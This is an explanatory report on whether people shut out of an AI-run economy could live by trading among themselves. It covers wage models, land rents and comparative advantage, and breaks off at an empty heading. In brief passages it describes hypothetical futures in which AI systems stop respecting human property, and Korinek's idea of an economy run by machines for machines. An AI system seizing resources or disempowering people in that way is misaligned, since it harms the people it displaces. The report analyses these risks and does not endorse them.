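# Can humans sustain a separate economy alongside an AI-dominated one?

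## What a separate human economy means and who would need one

A separate human economy is an arrangement in which people with no place in an economy run by artificial intelligence (AI) produce mainly for one another and buy little from outside. It is a thought experiment, because no AI-run economy exists yet. People raise the idea when asking what would happen to those who live by their work once machines can do the same work for less. Today a person without property can get food and housing because an employer pays for their time. If AI systems did nearly all valuable work, that person might have nothing to sell to the machines' owners. But they and their neighbours in the same position would still need to eat, and would still know how to farm, cook, build and teach. It is not obvious why they couldn't keep trading with each other.

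In this report, "the AI economy" means the part of the economy in which AI systems and the capital they run on do nearly all the work, whoever owns them. If its owners don't need everyone else but aren't hostile to them, could the rest survive in a closed system of trade while progress continues elsewhere? Would they have to agree to refuse outside goods, or would self-interest lead them to trade locally anyway?

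### What the scenario takes for granted

In this scenario, there is no violence, and the law still protects the property of rich and poor alike. The people who would need a separate economy own little that pays them an income, and nobody gives them enough money to live on.

Peaceful coexistence between the two economies is a strong assumption. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) sketches several futures after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In one of them, called a dual economy, AI systems manage their own earnings but respect human ownership of physical capital. Humans and AI both accumulate capital, and the human share of the total shrinks towards zero. In the next future, the two economies come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and the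 AI stops respecting human property. The paper's dual economy separates all humans from AI, whereas the division in this report is between people who own part of the AI economy and people who don't.

Some AI safety researchers worry that even the peaceful version could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation these depend on. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and people could in principle be well fed throughout.

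Several realistic policies would make a separate human economy unnecessary. A universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, would let people buy from the AI economy without selling it anything. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has adopted one permanently. They add that a payment fixed in money terms would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy, and that if one country alone taxes capital to fund the payments, the capital may leave. Universal basic capital would instead give each person rights to a share of capital income, so payments would grow with the capital stock. People would have to be barred from selling or accumulating these rights, since otherwise ownership would concentrate again.

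The other way out is that people go on being needed. How much turns on this is easiest to see in the model that Growiec and colleagues use. Output comes from physical capital combined with a cognitive input $S$, which is itself a mix of human work $H$ and AI:

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on human work, and $\omega$ measures how well AI can stand in for people. If $\beta = \tfrac12$ and $\omega = -1$, AI is a tool that needs a person to use it, and $S$ can never exceed twice $H$, however much AI we add. Because human work is the bottleneck, people still collect about 99% of what is paid for cognitive input when there are a hundred units of AI to each unit of human work. If $\omega = 1$ instead, AI can replace people outright, so the cap disappears and the human share at the same ratio falls to about 1%.

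In an intermediate case, AI can fully automate some essential tasks but can't do others at all. Workers move into the remaining tasks, where labour is scarce and well paid, and the human share of income holds up in the long run. Lasting demand for human nurses, priests or judges would have this effect if those services were essential enough. A separate economy becomes necessary only if such demand runs out or employs too few people.

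People can earn a good living from a small share of an enormous economy, so a shrinking share doesn't by itself mean shrinking wages. But Growiec and colleagues write that workers whose jobs AI can fully automate will earn what it costs to have the machine do the task, so their wages will fall if that cost drops far enough.

### A few ideas from economics

The subsistence wage is the lowest wage that buys the food, shelter and energy a person needs to live. If those cost $20 a day, a $15-a-day job doesn't pay enough to live on, however many such jobs are available.

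The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can bake 100 loaves or build 50 chairs in a day, and a carpenter can bake 4 loaves or build 4 chairs. The robot is better at both jobs, which economists call an absolute advantage. But the robot gives up two loaves for each chair it builds, and the carpenter gives up only one, so the carpenter has the comparative advantage in chairs. If a chair trades for a loaf and a half, both do better than they would by making everything themselves.

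That result is correct, but people often read too much into it. It shows only that the carpenter ends up with more than they could make alone. If four loaves a day is too little to live on, six may also be too little. The example also assumes that the carpenter has wood, an oven and somewhere to work.

The last of these involves rent, the price of using land or another resource in fixed supply, which is set by the highest bidder. A field that would earn a potato grower $200 a year and a data-centre operator $5,000 will rent for close to $5,000 if two operators want it, and the potato grower has to match that or leave. A grower who already owns the field can stay, but gives up that rent.

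A group is in autarky when it trades with no one outside it, like a farm family that eats only what it grows. Whether such a group can live well depends partly on whether being small makes it less productive. Under constant returns to scale, doubling every input exactly doubles output. Two identical bakeries make twice as much bread as one, and each baker is as productive in a village with one bakery as in a city with a thousand. If whole economies worked this way, a small copy of today's economy would give its members today's standard of living. The economist Pascual Restrepo's "no-AI zone", an imagined group of workers who set up production as it was before AI, relies on constant returns, which hold less well for microchips and vaccines than for bread.

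### How separate is separate?

It is more useful to think of separation between economies as a matter of degree. An economy is a group of people, firms and AI systems that trade more with each other than with everyone else. Where one economy ends is partly a matter of choice. For example, a worker belongs to a company, the company belongs to a national economy, and both belong to the world economy.

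In this picture, two clusters can become more separate without anybody leaving. If AI systems can find each other, bargain and settle payment with far less time and expense than they can with people, trade among them will grow much faster than trade between them and us. The human cluster might trade as much as it did before and still end up as a small, thinly connected part of a much larger economy. Tariffs and political breakdown can also separate clusters, as they have many times before.

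Separateness comes in degrees, and a rough measure is the share of a group's income and spending that involves outsiders. A share of zero means full autarky, with no imported medicines, spare parts or phones. Very few groups have lived like that by choice.

A more plausible arrangement is a local economy with some outside trade. Members grow food, build houses, look after children and repair things for each other, and buy the few goods they can't make. Money spent on an outside antibiotic or solar panel is called leakage because it stops circulating within the group. A group that buys solar panels every year must sell something every year, run down its savings or receive gifts. The Old Order Amish, who keep some outside trade and limit it by their own rules, come closer to this arrangement than to complete self-sufficiency.

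Selling human services to the owners of the AI economy is different from having a separate human economy, though the two can look similar from inside a village. A violinist who plays at a data-centre owner's parties is taking part in the AI economy, because her income depends on rich buyers and her job disappears if they lose interest in live music. If a baker sells mostly to such violinists, he indirectly depends on the same outside money. A town full of such people might be comfortable to live in, but its survival would not show whether people can support themselves by trading with one another.

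These distinctions help settle whether members must coordinate. People with nothing to sell outside can't buy outside either once their savings are gone, so they need no pact to keep them trading locally. A group in the middle of the range, whose members earn a little outside money, may well need rules. If machine-made shoes cost a tenth of what the local cobbler charges, every member saves by buying them, but the cobbler loses his living and can no longer buy bread.

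### Who would be exposed

A person's exposure depends mainly on what they own, because ownership remains when wages go. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally something is spread, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies, according to figures that Growiec and colleagues take from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). Ownership of technology startups is even more concentrated. For comparison, the highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

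The order of those numbers matters more than their exact size. Income is the least unequal because most of it comes from work, and everyone has one brain to work with. Full automation would shift income from work to the assets that the fewest people hold.

A headcount is more useful than a coefficient for showing how many people would be left with nothing. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stock in 2022. Someone with a small index fund might do well out of explosive growth, but people who own no shares would still have no stock wealth, however much the market rose.

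Many people in the poorer half own something, typically a house or part of one. Trammell and Patel regard a cheap house as nearly the worst asset to hold through a leap in automation, because it doesn't help make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't want it. Part of its price comes from being near other people and their jobs, and that nearness will matter less. They point out that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

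That argument is sound for investment returns, but it partly reverses for a separate economy. A house that no one in the AI economy wants still shelters its owner, who therefore already has one of the three things that a subsistence wage has to buy, while a tenant still has to pay rent. Among people with no shares, renters would be in trouble first, and those with a paid-off home and some usable land would have the best chance of living by local trade.

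Outside the rich countries, the exposed group could include most of the population. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, which Trammell and Patel attribute largely to imported capital and know-how making their underused labour productive. Full automation removes that route to growth. A government with little AI capital inside its borders might want to pay its citizens a basic income but have very little to tax.

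### How much paid work AI can do in late 2026

None of this has happened yet, but the technology is advancing quickly. The best direct measure is the test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project, at a median cost of $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's work acceptable.

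In October 2025 the best AI agent managed 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the rate had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, partly because of better tools and a second AI agent that criticised the first one's drafts. In November, results released with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2, the AI developer's newest public model, at 41.3%.

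The test leaves out physical labour and any project that requires dealing with people, so 41.3% does not mean that AI can do close to two-fifths of all jobs. Ordinary office work also seems harder to automate than self-contained commissions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular work of their own research institute, Epoch AI. The best two met 65% of the standard expected of staff, and every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could usually do it in one try. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard either.

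Automating physical work is further off, mostly because robots are too expensive. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that they compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%, but it could easily grow faster if AI speeds up robot design and manufacturing. Robot prices affect when anyone would need a separate economy, because such an economy would consist largely of growing, building and mending. As long as people are cheaper than robots at those jobs, somebody in the main economy will pay them to do the work.

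Most people still live by wages. In November 2026, the American unemployment rate was 4.03%, and about 81% of people of prime working age had a job, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

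## The argument that people could always trade among themselves

If people shut out of the AI economy can keep working for each other as they used to, progress elsewhere shouldn't make them poorer. Cheap goods from outside would harm local producers less than most people expect. Economists can also prove, under certain assumptions, that total wages never fall below their old level, but those assumptions are the weak point of the argument.

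### Why cheap goods don't undercut people who can't buy them

A village baker and cobbler with no outside income, savings or credit would still have reason to trade with each other if an automated factory nearby sold shoes for $1. The baker could get a dollar only by selling bread to an economy whose machines bake it for a cent a loaf, so he would have to sell a hundred loaves to buy the factory's shoes. If the cobbler asked ten loaves for a pair, the baker would go to him, even without any loyalty to the village or agreement to boycott the factory.

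If outsiders paid well for bread, say 20 cents a loaf, the factory's shoes would cost the baker only five loaves, so he would sell bread outside and buy his shoes there. The cobbler would lose a customer, but only because the village had found something that outsiders wanted.

Behind the example is an accounting identity that holds for any group:

$$\text{purchases outside} = \text{sales outside} + \text{gifts} + \text{new borrowing} + \text{savings spent}$$

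If everything on the right is zero, the group buys nothing outside at any price. Cutting the price of the factory's shoes from $1 to one cent would then make no difference to the cobbler.

But cheap outside goods can wipe out a local trade even in a village with very little money to spend. Suppose a few villagers have pensions worth $2,000 a year in total. At $40 a pair, that money could buy 50 pairs of factory shoes. At $1 a pair, it could buy 2,000, enough to put every local cobbler out of work. The villagers would then have shoes for almost nothing, and the cobblers could turn to work that the pensions are too small to buy from outside. The village as a whole would gain, although a cobbler too old to learn a new trade might not.

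The identity also applies to renting a field or buying diesel from an outsider. People who can't afford the factory's shoes can't afford to rent land from the factory's owner either. Villagers who already have what they need for their work would go on trading with one another, but the trade balance doesn't ensure that they have it.

### How wages work in Restrepo's model

A more ambitious argument concerns pay in the main economy. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. He assumes compute then grows without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

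For each kind of work $\omega$, the amount that gets done is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the compute assigned to that work, and $\alpha$ is the compute it takes to match one unit of human labour. If $\alpha$ is 10, ten units of compute do what one person does. Total output depends on all the kinds of work together, with constant returns to scale.

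Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples of such work include feeding people and producing energy. AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, perhaps with people working alongside it, because a fixed human workforce can't keep up with growing compute. Other work is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, literature and possibly academic economics. People may keep some of this work to themselves, but only where wages are too low to make automation worthwhile, so it won't make them rich.

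In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the total stock of compute, $A$ is the output from one more unit of it, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of them at whichever task they can do that takes the most compute. People add to output as extra compute would, so a worker with skill $s$ earns $A c_s$. If one more unit of compute yields $2 of output and an hour of a nurse's work takes ten units, the nurse earns $20 an hour. Employers won't pay more, because they could use the compute instead. If one of them paid less, a rival could profit by hiring the nurse and using the ten units elsewhere.

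This wage stays the same as the economy grows. Suppose there are 100 workers, each worth ten units of compute. If machines have 1,000 units, people earn half of all income. Once machines have 999,000 units, people's share falls to a thousandth, though each person's pay hasn't changed. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a human brain and up to $10^{54}$ for all the computers that might eventually exist. On these estimates, labour's share of income falls to almost nothing.

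Very cheap AI doesn't have to drive workers' buying power down to nothing, because it can make goods cheaper too. Imagine an economy that makes only bread. If a machine can bake a loaf for a cent, a baker earns only a cent per loaf, but bread also sells for a cent, so someone who bakes 40 loaves can still buy 40 loaves. Trammell (2025) makes the general version of this point in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People ask why anyone would hire them at a decent wage when a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He replies that, with constant returns, that kilowatt-hour can now produce a lot of valuable things, so the owners of power plants get rich and the worker is no worse off.

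### The proof that total wages can't fall

Restrepo's Proposition 6 is that total wages never fall below their pre-AI level during the transition. The proof relies on the no-AI zone.

Suppose that before AI, 100 workers each produce and earn 1 unit, and that after AI arrives the average wage falls to 0.7. Ten workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce then leave to produce things in the old way. With constant returns, a tenth of the workforce makes a tenth of the old output, which is 10 units. The AI economy loses what those ten workers were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages, or 7 units. Total output therefore rises by 3 units.

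But competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available resources, so there can't be 3 free units lying around. If there were, somebody could hire ten people at 0.8 each, set them to work by the old methods, sell the 10 units they make and keep 2. Rivals would copy the idea and bid up wages until the profit was gone. If $w$ is the average wage in the AI economy, moving the ten workers must not raise output:

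$$10 - 10w \le 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \ge 1$$

The zone can hold up wages even if nobody moves there, just as an outside job offer can get someone a raise from their current employer.

The idea is older than the current wave of AI. Assuming constant returns, competitive markets and a steady interest rate, Caselli and Manning (2017) found in *Robot Arithmetic* that almost any new technology raises average real wages, provided that it doesn't make machinery and other investment goods more expensive relative to consumer goods. Their method is less useful when robots are perfect substitutes for people, a case in which it gives wages and prices of zero. They describe this as total abundance and note that a different model is needed to show how an economy could get there.

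If the assumptions of Proposition 6 hold, the average worker never needs a separate economy, because the main economy pays at least as well. People would need a separate economy only if one of those assumptions failed, and depending on which assumption it was, the same failure might ruin the separate economy too.

### Where the proof can fail

A separate economy could survive weak competition better than it could survive other failures. In *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) warn that the owners of AI firms might gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer earn what they add to output. Caselli and Manning find that wages can also fall if new technology lets firms charge larger mark-ups. If people who each add 1.5 units to the AI economy earned only 0.7, they could leave, produce 1 unit each and be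 better off. The option of leaving would protect them when competition among employers no longer did, as long as the owners didn't use their political power to close it off.

A second weakness is that the proposition concerns total wages, which can rise even if some people's wages fall sharply. Suppose output by the old methods is $2\sqrt{FM}$, where $F$ is the number of farmers and $M$ the number of mechanics. Fifty of each make 100 units, and everyone earns 1. After AI arrives, mechanics might earn 4 and farmers 0.25. Total wages would more than double, from 100 to 212.5, but every farmer would lose three-quarters of his income.

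The farmers can't earn more by leaving to work on their own. Without mechanics they produce nothing, because production requires both skills. If they hire mechanics at the going wage of 4, their best option is one mechanic for every sixteen farmers. Together they make 8 units, the mechanic gets 4, and each farmer is left with 0.25, the same as before. Even a group that starts with some mechanics does badly if the mix is wrong. Nine farmers and one mechanic make 6 units, while five of each would make 10.

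Retraining would help. If half of the fifty farmers became mechanics, the group would make 50 units, or 1 each, and return to its old standard of living. This is the logic behind another of Caselli and Manning's results, that all workers gain from new technology if they can move freely between occupations. But retraining takes years, and a newly trained mechanic could earn 4 outside, so the group would have trouble keeping him.

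The people excluded are unlikely to be representative of the workforce. In Restrepo's model, the best-paid workers are those whose skills take the most compute to replace, and they have little reason to leave the AI-dominated economy. A separate economy would have a better mix of skills if AI displaced surgeons and engineers along with drivers and clerks. Its prospects would also depend on how suddenly AI displaced people. Restrepo expects pay to change gradually if compute is scarce when AI learns to do a job. If compute is already plentiful, pay for a skill drops abruptly when AI masters its last remaining task.

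The assumption of constant returns is easier to defend for a large group than for a small one. The usual argument for it, which Caselli and Manning repeat, is that people can always copy a production process that works. Trammell thinks it's a reasonable approximation for today's economies, partly because opening the border between two similar countries doesn't raise output much in either. That is decent evidence about countries, but not about groups of a few thousand people.

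Thompson and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that Restrepo's formula for output covers what people want as well as what they can make. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment, so doubling everything would not make them exactly twice as well off. This is a fair criticism of his account of the AI economy, but it matters less for the members of a no-AI zone, who would be about as rich as before and would presumably want much the same things.

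Land and energy are a bigger problem. Restrepo assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He concedes that if other inputs are scarce too, "the logic breaks down", because the no-AI zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AGI should help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. He adds that we own these inputs "just as we own labor".

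That last step doesn't work for the people who would need a separate economy. Everyone owns their own labour, but many people own no land. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay from the automation company Mechanize, similarly argues that full automation would probably make most people much better off even if wages collapsed, because people also have income from investments. That may be right for people with investments, but not everyone has them.

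### The missing machines

The phrase "before AI" is also misleading, because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all and automates nothing. Today's workers use tractors, power stations and software, and their wages reflect it. Thompson and colleagues therefore doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Even if Proposition 6 holds exactly as stated, wages could fall far below what people earn now.

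People who left to form a no-AI zone would need machines, and they would have to compete with the AI economy for capital. Trammell describes how this competition could hurt workers even with constant returns. Suppose investors can put their money into robots and data centres that run without people, or into tools that people use. They divide it so that both earn the same return. If the robots improve much faster than the tools, investors shift capital from the tools to the robots, and workers become less productive.

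A simple formula shows how strong this could be. Let output per worker be $2\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of machines per worker, and let each machine rent for $r$. An employer adds machines until one more would bring in no more than its rent, which happens at $k = 1/r^2$. Output is then $2/r$, rent takes $1/r$, and the worker gets the remaining $1/r$. If demand from the AI economy raises the rent tenfold, each worker has a hundredth of the machines and earns a tenth of the pay.

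How likely this is depends partly on whether returns on capital stay high. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why new technology would raise the interest rate, which in most standard models depends on how patient people are and how fast the economy grows. But they compared economies that weren't growing, and an AI boom could raise growth a lot. Trammell also notes that wages can hold up or rise if the tools people use improve fast enough.

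A group that already owned its machines could keep using them and give up the rent they could earn. A group without any could build simple ones by hand, use those to build better ones, and save over the years as earlier generations did. It might eventually regain the old standard of living, but its members would need something to live on in the meantime.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

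A looser version of this debate, familiar to many people, is about whether comparative advantage guarantees jobs for humans. In the best-known defence, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage could let people keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes, though he calls this possible, not certain. In his example, the compute for an hour-long medical appointment creates $1,000 of value, while a human doctor creates $200. The same compute could create $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would lose $1,000 of value. The human doctor therefore keeps her job, although the AI is five times better at it.

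Smith goes further and claims that no amount of cheap compute would weaken the argument, because as AI makes society richer, people will want more from it, and diverting compute from its best use will mean giving up more and more value. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the value of one more unit of compute settles at a constant, because with enough compute the AI economy can do the engineering and see the patients too. The doctor still has work, but her pay stops rising. Restrepo notes that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it can make both goods and set the price at which they trade.

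Smith himself notes that his argument works only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people. Compute meets this condition because human brains don't run on chips, but energy and land don't, because people need them too. He gives the example of horses, which were replaced even though they had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Motor vehicles were a better use of the urban land and human effort that went into keeping horses, so owners got rid of their horses. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he said the real economic danger of AI was that it would take too much land and energy, and he called for some limit on data centres.

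In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman asked Smith why an owner who cared only about wealth would spend resources on feeding and housing workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Compute is limited today, but farmland can be turned into solar farms that help produce more of it. Smith answered that this depends on technology. They ended up agreeing on most points. People will have plenty of work if there is a lasting obstacle to making more AI, or if governments create one by capping the energy that data centres use. Sharing out wealth would also protect people, whether or not they have jobs. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, although Smith added that this would also require AI to replace every human skill.

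Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether computing power will stay scarce. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, which gives Smith some support. But specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, and owners can add computing power by building more chips even if each chip is no cheaper. According to figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has since grown about a thousandfold again. It would be unwise to count on computing power staying scarce.

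Even where comparative advantage applies, someone who gains from trade can still earn less than the subsistence wage, as the carpenter may on six loaves a day. The theory implies only that people earn at least what they could make alone, which is almost nothing for someone with no land or tools. Restrepo proves a much higher minimum because he compares wages with what a whole group of people with different skills could make together, assuming they have everything they need.

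Falling prices could help people on very low pay. In the bread-only economy, the baker's pay and the cost of his food fall together, so he never goes hungry. Real people also need housing and heating, and the prices of these may hold steady or rise while pay falls. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AGI could push wages below what people need to stay alive, because it could do both their current work and any new work they might move into. In the comments on Trammell's post, he and Trammell agree that the main conditions for falling wages are that machines substitute almost perfectly for people and that returns diminish as the number of machines grows. Barnett finds it fairly plausible that these conditions will eventually bring wages below subsistence. Trammell doesn't take a position, but says he may be the more pessimistic of the two because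 capital can move out of the tools that people use.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman raises other objections to Smith: patients won't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate, explaining a task to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and the available jobs may change too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons not to hire a human in an economy full of AI, but they matter much less in a village that can't afford the AI surgeon and has to choose between a human surgeon and none. Newman also argues that it makes little sense to give valuable materials to a person when an AI could make something better from them, and this does affect the village. Its cobbler needs leather, a workshop and electricity, and unless the village has its own supply, he has to pay what the AI economy would pay for them.

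## Competition with AI for land, energy and materials

A separate economy can manage without outside customers, but it still needs land, fuel and materials. If buyers in the AI economy want the same resources, they can outbid people for them without using force. The proof that total wages can't fall doesn't account for this competition. Restrepo replied that wages and rents combined would still rise. A simple model that includes land supports his reply, but it also shows that this rise does little to help tenants.

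### A hundred workers on a hundred acres

Suppose output depends on labour $L$ and land $T$, with constant returns when both grow together:

$$Y = L^{0.7}\,T^{0.3}$$

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and an acre rents for what one more acre would add:

$$w = 0.7\left(\frac{T}{L}\right)^{0.3} \qquad r = 0.3\left(\frac{L}{T}\right)^{0.7}$$

We start with 100 workers on 100 acres. AI then adds the equivalent of 9,900 more workers, and the amount of land stays the same.

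| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 2,512 |
| Wage per worker | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Rent per acre | 0.30 | 7.54 |
| All human wages | 70 | 17.6 |
| All rents | 30 | 753.6 |
| Human wages plus rents | 100 | 771.2 |

Restrepo is right about the total, which rises almost eightfold even without the 1,741 units that go to the owners of the AI. If each of the hundred people owned one acre, each would get 7.7 units a year instead of 1. But if ten of them owned all the land, those ten would get about 75 each and the other ninety would get 0.18 each.

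The ninety can't earn more by setting up a no-AI zone. Ten people on ten acres can still produce 10 units by the old methods, but the land now rents for about 75, so they would still owe 65 after handing over the whole harvest. They could rent less land, and the best choice is a hundredth of an acre each, roughly the floor area of a small flat. Each person would then grow 0.25 units and keep 0.18 after rent, the same as the wage outside the zone.

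If a person needs 0.5 units to live, the wage drops below subsistence once AI has added the equivalent of about 207 workers, far fewer than 9,900.

How far wages fall depends heavily on how much land matters in production. The exponent of 0.3 means landowners collect 30% of all income, which suits a farming society better than a modern one. With an exponent of 0.05, the same hundredfold increase in labour would cut wages by only about a fifth. However, land's share might not stay small. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) note that if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share of income grows as they become plentiful.

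The same arithmetic applies to anything else that both economies need and whose supply is slow to expand, including building materials and household electricity, two of Newman's examples.

### Why owners might leave too

Someone who owns an acre can keep growing 1 unit a year on it. But leasing the acre would bring in 7.5 units a year, so the owner could stop farming and live far better.

This benefits the owner but may hurt the neighbours, since each lease removes a field, and possibly a customer, from local trade. A landlord with ten tenants faces an even simpler choice, because he used to collect 3 units a year from their ten acres and could now collect 75 by replacing them with a different tenant.

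Selling land is riskier than leasing it. At an interest rate of 5%, an acre that rents for 7.5 units is worth about 150 units, up from 6 before AI. An owner who sold for 10 just before the boom would have thought it a good price, but would have missed the rise to 150. An owner who sells for 150 and spends the money is left without rental income when a day's work buys very little.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect many people to sell their land. Humans may be less patient than AI systems, and AI systems may get more out of the land and so be able to outbid any human buyer. They therefore suggest that it might be necessary to bar people from transferring some of what they own, creating a kind of human "reservation" in an AI-dominated world. Some groups already forbid their members to sell land to outsiders. For energy, which people use up, Korinek and Stiglitz propose permanent rights to a yearly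 supply, or an income that keeps pace with its price.

Property tax can push out an owner who wants to stay. A 1% tax on an acre worth 150 units is 1.5 units a year, which is more than the acre produces by the old methods. Owners must also pay in outside money, which they don't have if they trade only with their neighbours. In this example, leasing out a fifth of the acre would cover the bill. That works for a field but not for a small plot with a house on it. Many American states tax farmland on its value as a farm instead of what a developer would pay, and a similar rule here would remove most of the problem.

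Economists tend to like land taxes because taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that revenue from such a tax could compensate workers without discouraging production. In the example, 7% of the new rents would make up for the entire fall in human wages. Without that compensation, the same tax would make it harder for self-sufficient people to stay where they are.

### Barnett's argument about wages

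Barnett uses a production function of the same form, with capital $K$ where the example has land, and $A$ for the level of technology:

$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b}, \qquad w = aA\,L^{a-1}K^{b}$$

Adding labour lowers the wage because $a$ is less than 1, and AI that can fully replace people counts as added labour. More capital or better technology raises the wage. Whether the wage rises or falls therefore depends on whether labour, capital or technology grows fastest.

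Barnett thinks ordinary capital, such as factories and roads, could be the scarce factor in the short term. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and a long permitting process. If AI workers multiply faster than ordinary capital, each worker, human or AI, will have less capital to work with, and wages will fall. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, and Barnett finds it plausible that wages will keep rising for many years after AGI arrives.

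He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the things that investment can't increase, such as land and energy, will limit everything else. Farmland was the limit before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept most people close to subsistence.

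In that older world, wages had a floor. If pay fell too low, people starved, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. Machines remove this floor because they need less to keep running than people need to survive. Suppose the AI equivalent of one worker on the hundred acres takes 0.1 units to run. Owners will keep adding machines until the wage falls to 0.1, when there will be the equivalent of about 65,000 workers. If a hundred people who each need 0.5 units then starved, the supply of labour would barely change.

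Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He notes that this forecast is only about wages and that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, but the people in this scenario have none of these.

Barnett's two time horizons rest on different arguments, which aren't equally strong. It is hard to dispute that a finite planet eventually limits growth, but his illustration of food becoming too expensive involves AI using up land across the solar system, which could be a very long way off. A crash within 20 years would more likely come from a shortage of machines and infrastructure, and Barnett himself thinks new technology might advance fast enough to prevent that. People in a separate economy in the 2040s would probably worry more about diesel prices and local electricity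 supply than about a global land shortage.

### Humans and machines as two populations

Whereas Barnett models AI as a kind of labour, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, models it as a kind of population. In his framework, humans and machines both supply work and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. As he told the university's Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same.

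Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, asks how many humans and machines an economy could support indefinitely with a fixed supply of something like land or energy. Machines that aren't very productive use resources that could have supported people, but sufficiently productive machines let the economy support more people than it could without them. Whether people end up better or worse off depends on who controls the resources as well as on technology. That control depends on what each side owns at the start, how fast it accumulates more, and whether it can outwit or overpower the other. Korinek concludes that an economy run by machines for machines is possible.

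Korinek and Stiglitz describe how AI might compete with humans for resources. Humans turn food and housing into more humans about as efficiently as ever, while the technology for turning electricity and silicon into more AI keeps improving. At first, AI mostly raises the prices of things that matter little to ordinary people, such as silicon and programmers' time, and people gain from cheap goods. Later it competes with them for land and energy. The human population might then shrink without a famine, because fewer couples feel able to afford children and the space to raise them.

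That scenario involves AI systems that own themselves and buy things for their own use. If humans own the AI, the pressure on resources depends on what those humans want. An owner who reinvests everything in more data centres will bid as much for energy as an independent AI system would. An owner who stops reinvesting and spends the money on leisure may not compete for electricity but may pay a great deal for coastal land.

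Korinek and Stiglitz also show how people can lose even when their pay buys as many manufactured goods as before. If jobs are in the city centre and the rich outbid workers for homes there, workers have to live further out and spend more of the day travelling. A separate economy would have an advantage because its members work for one another and could all move to cheaper land together.

### What happened to horses

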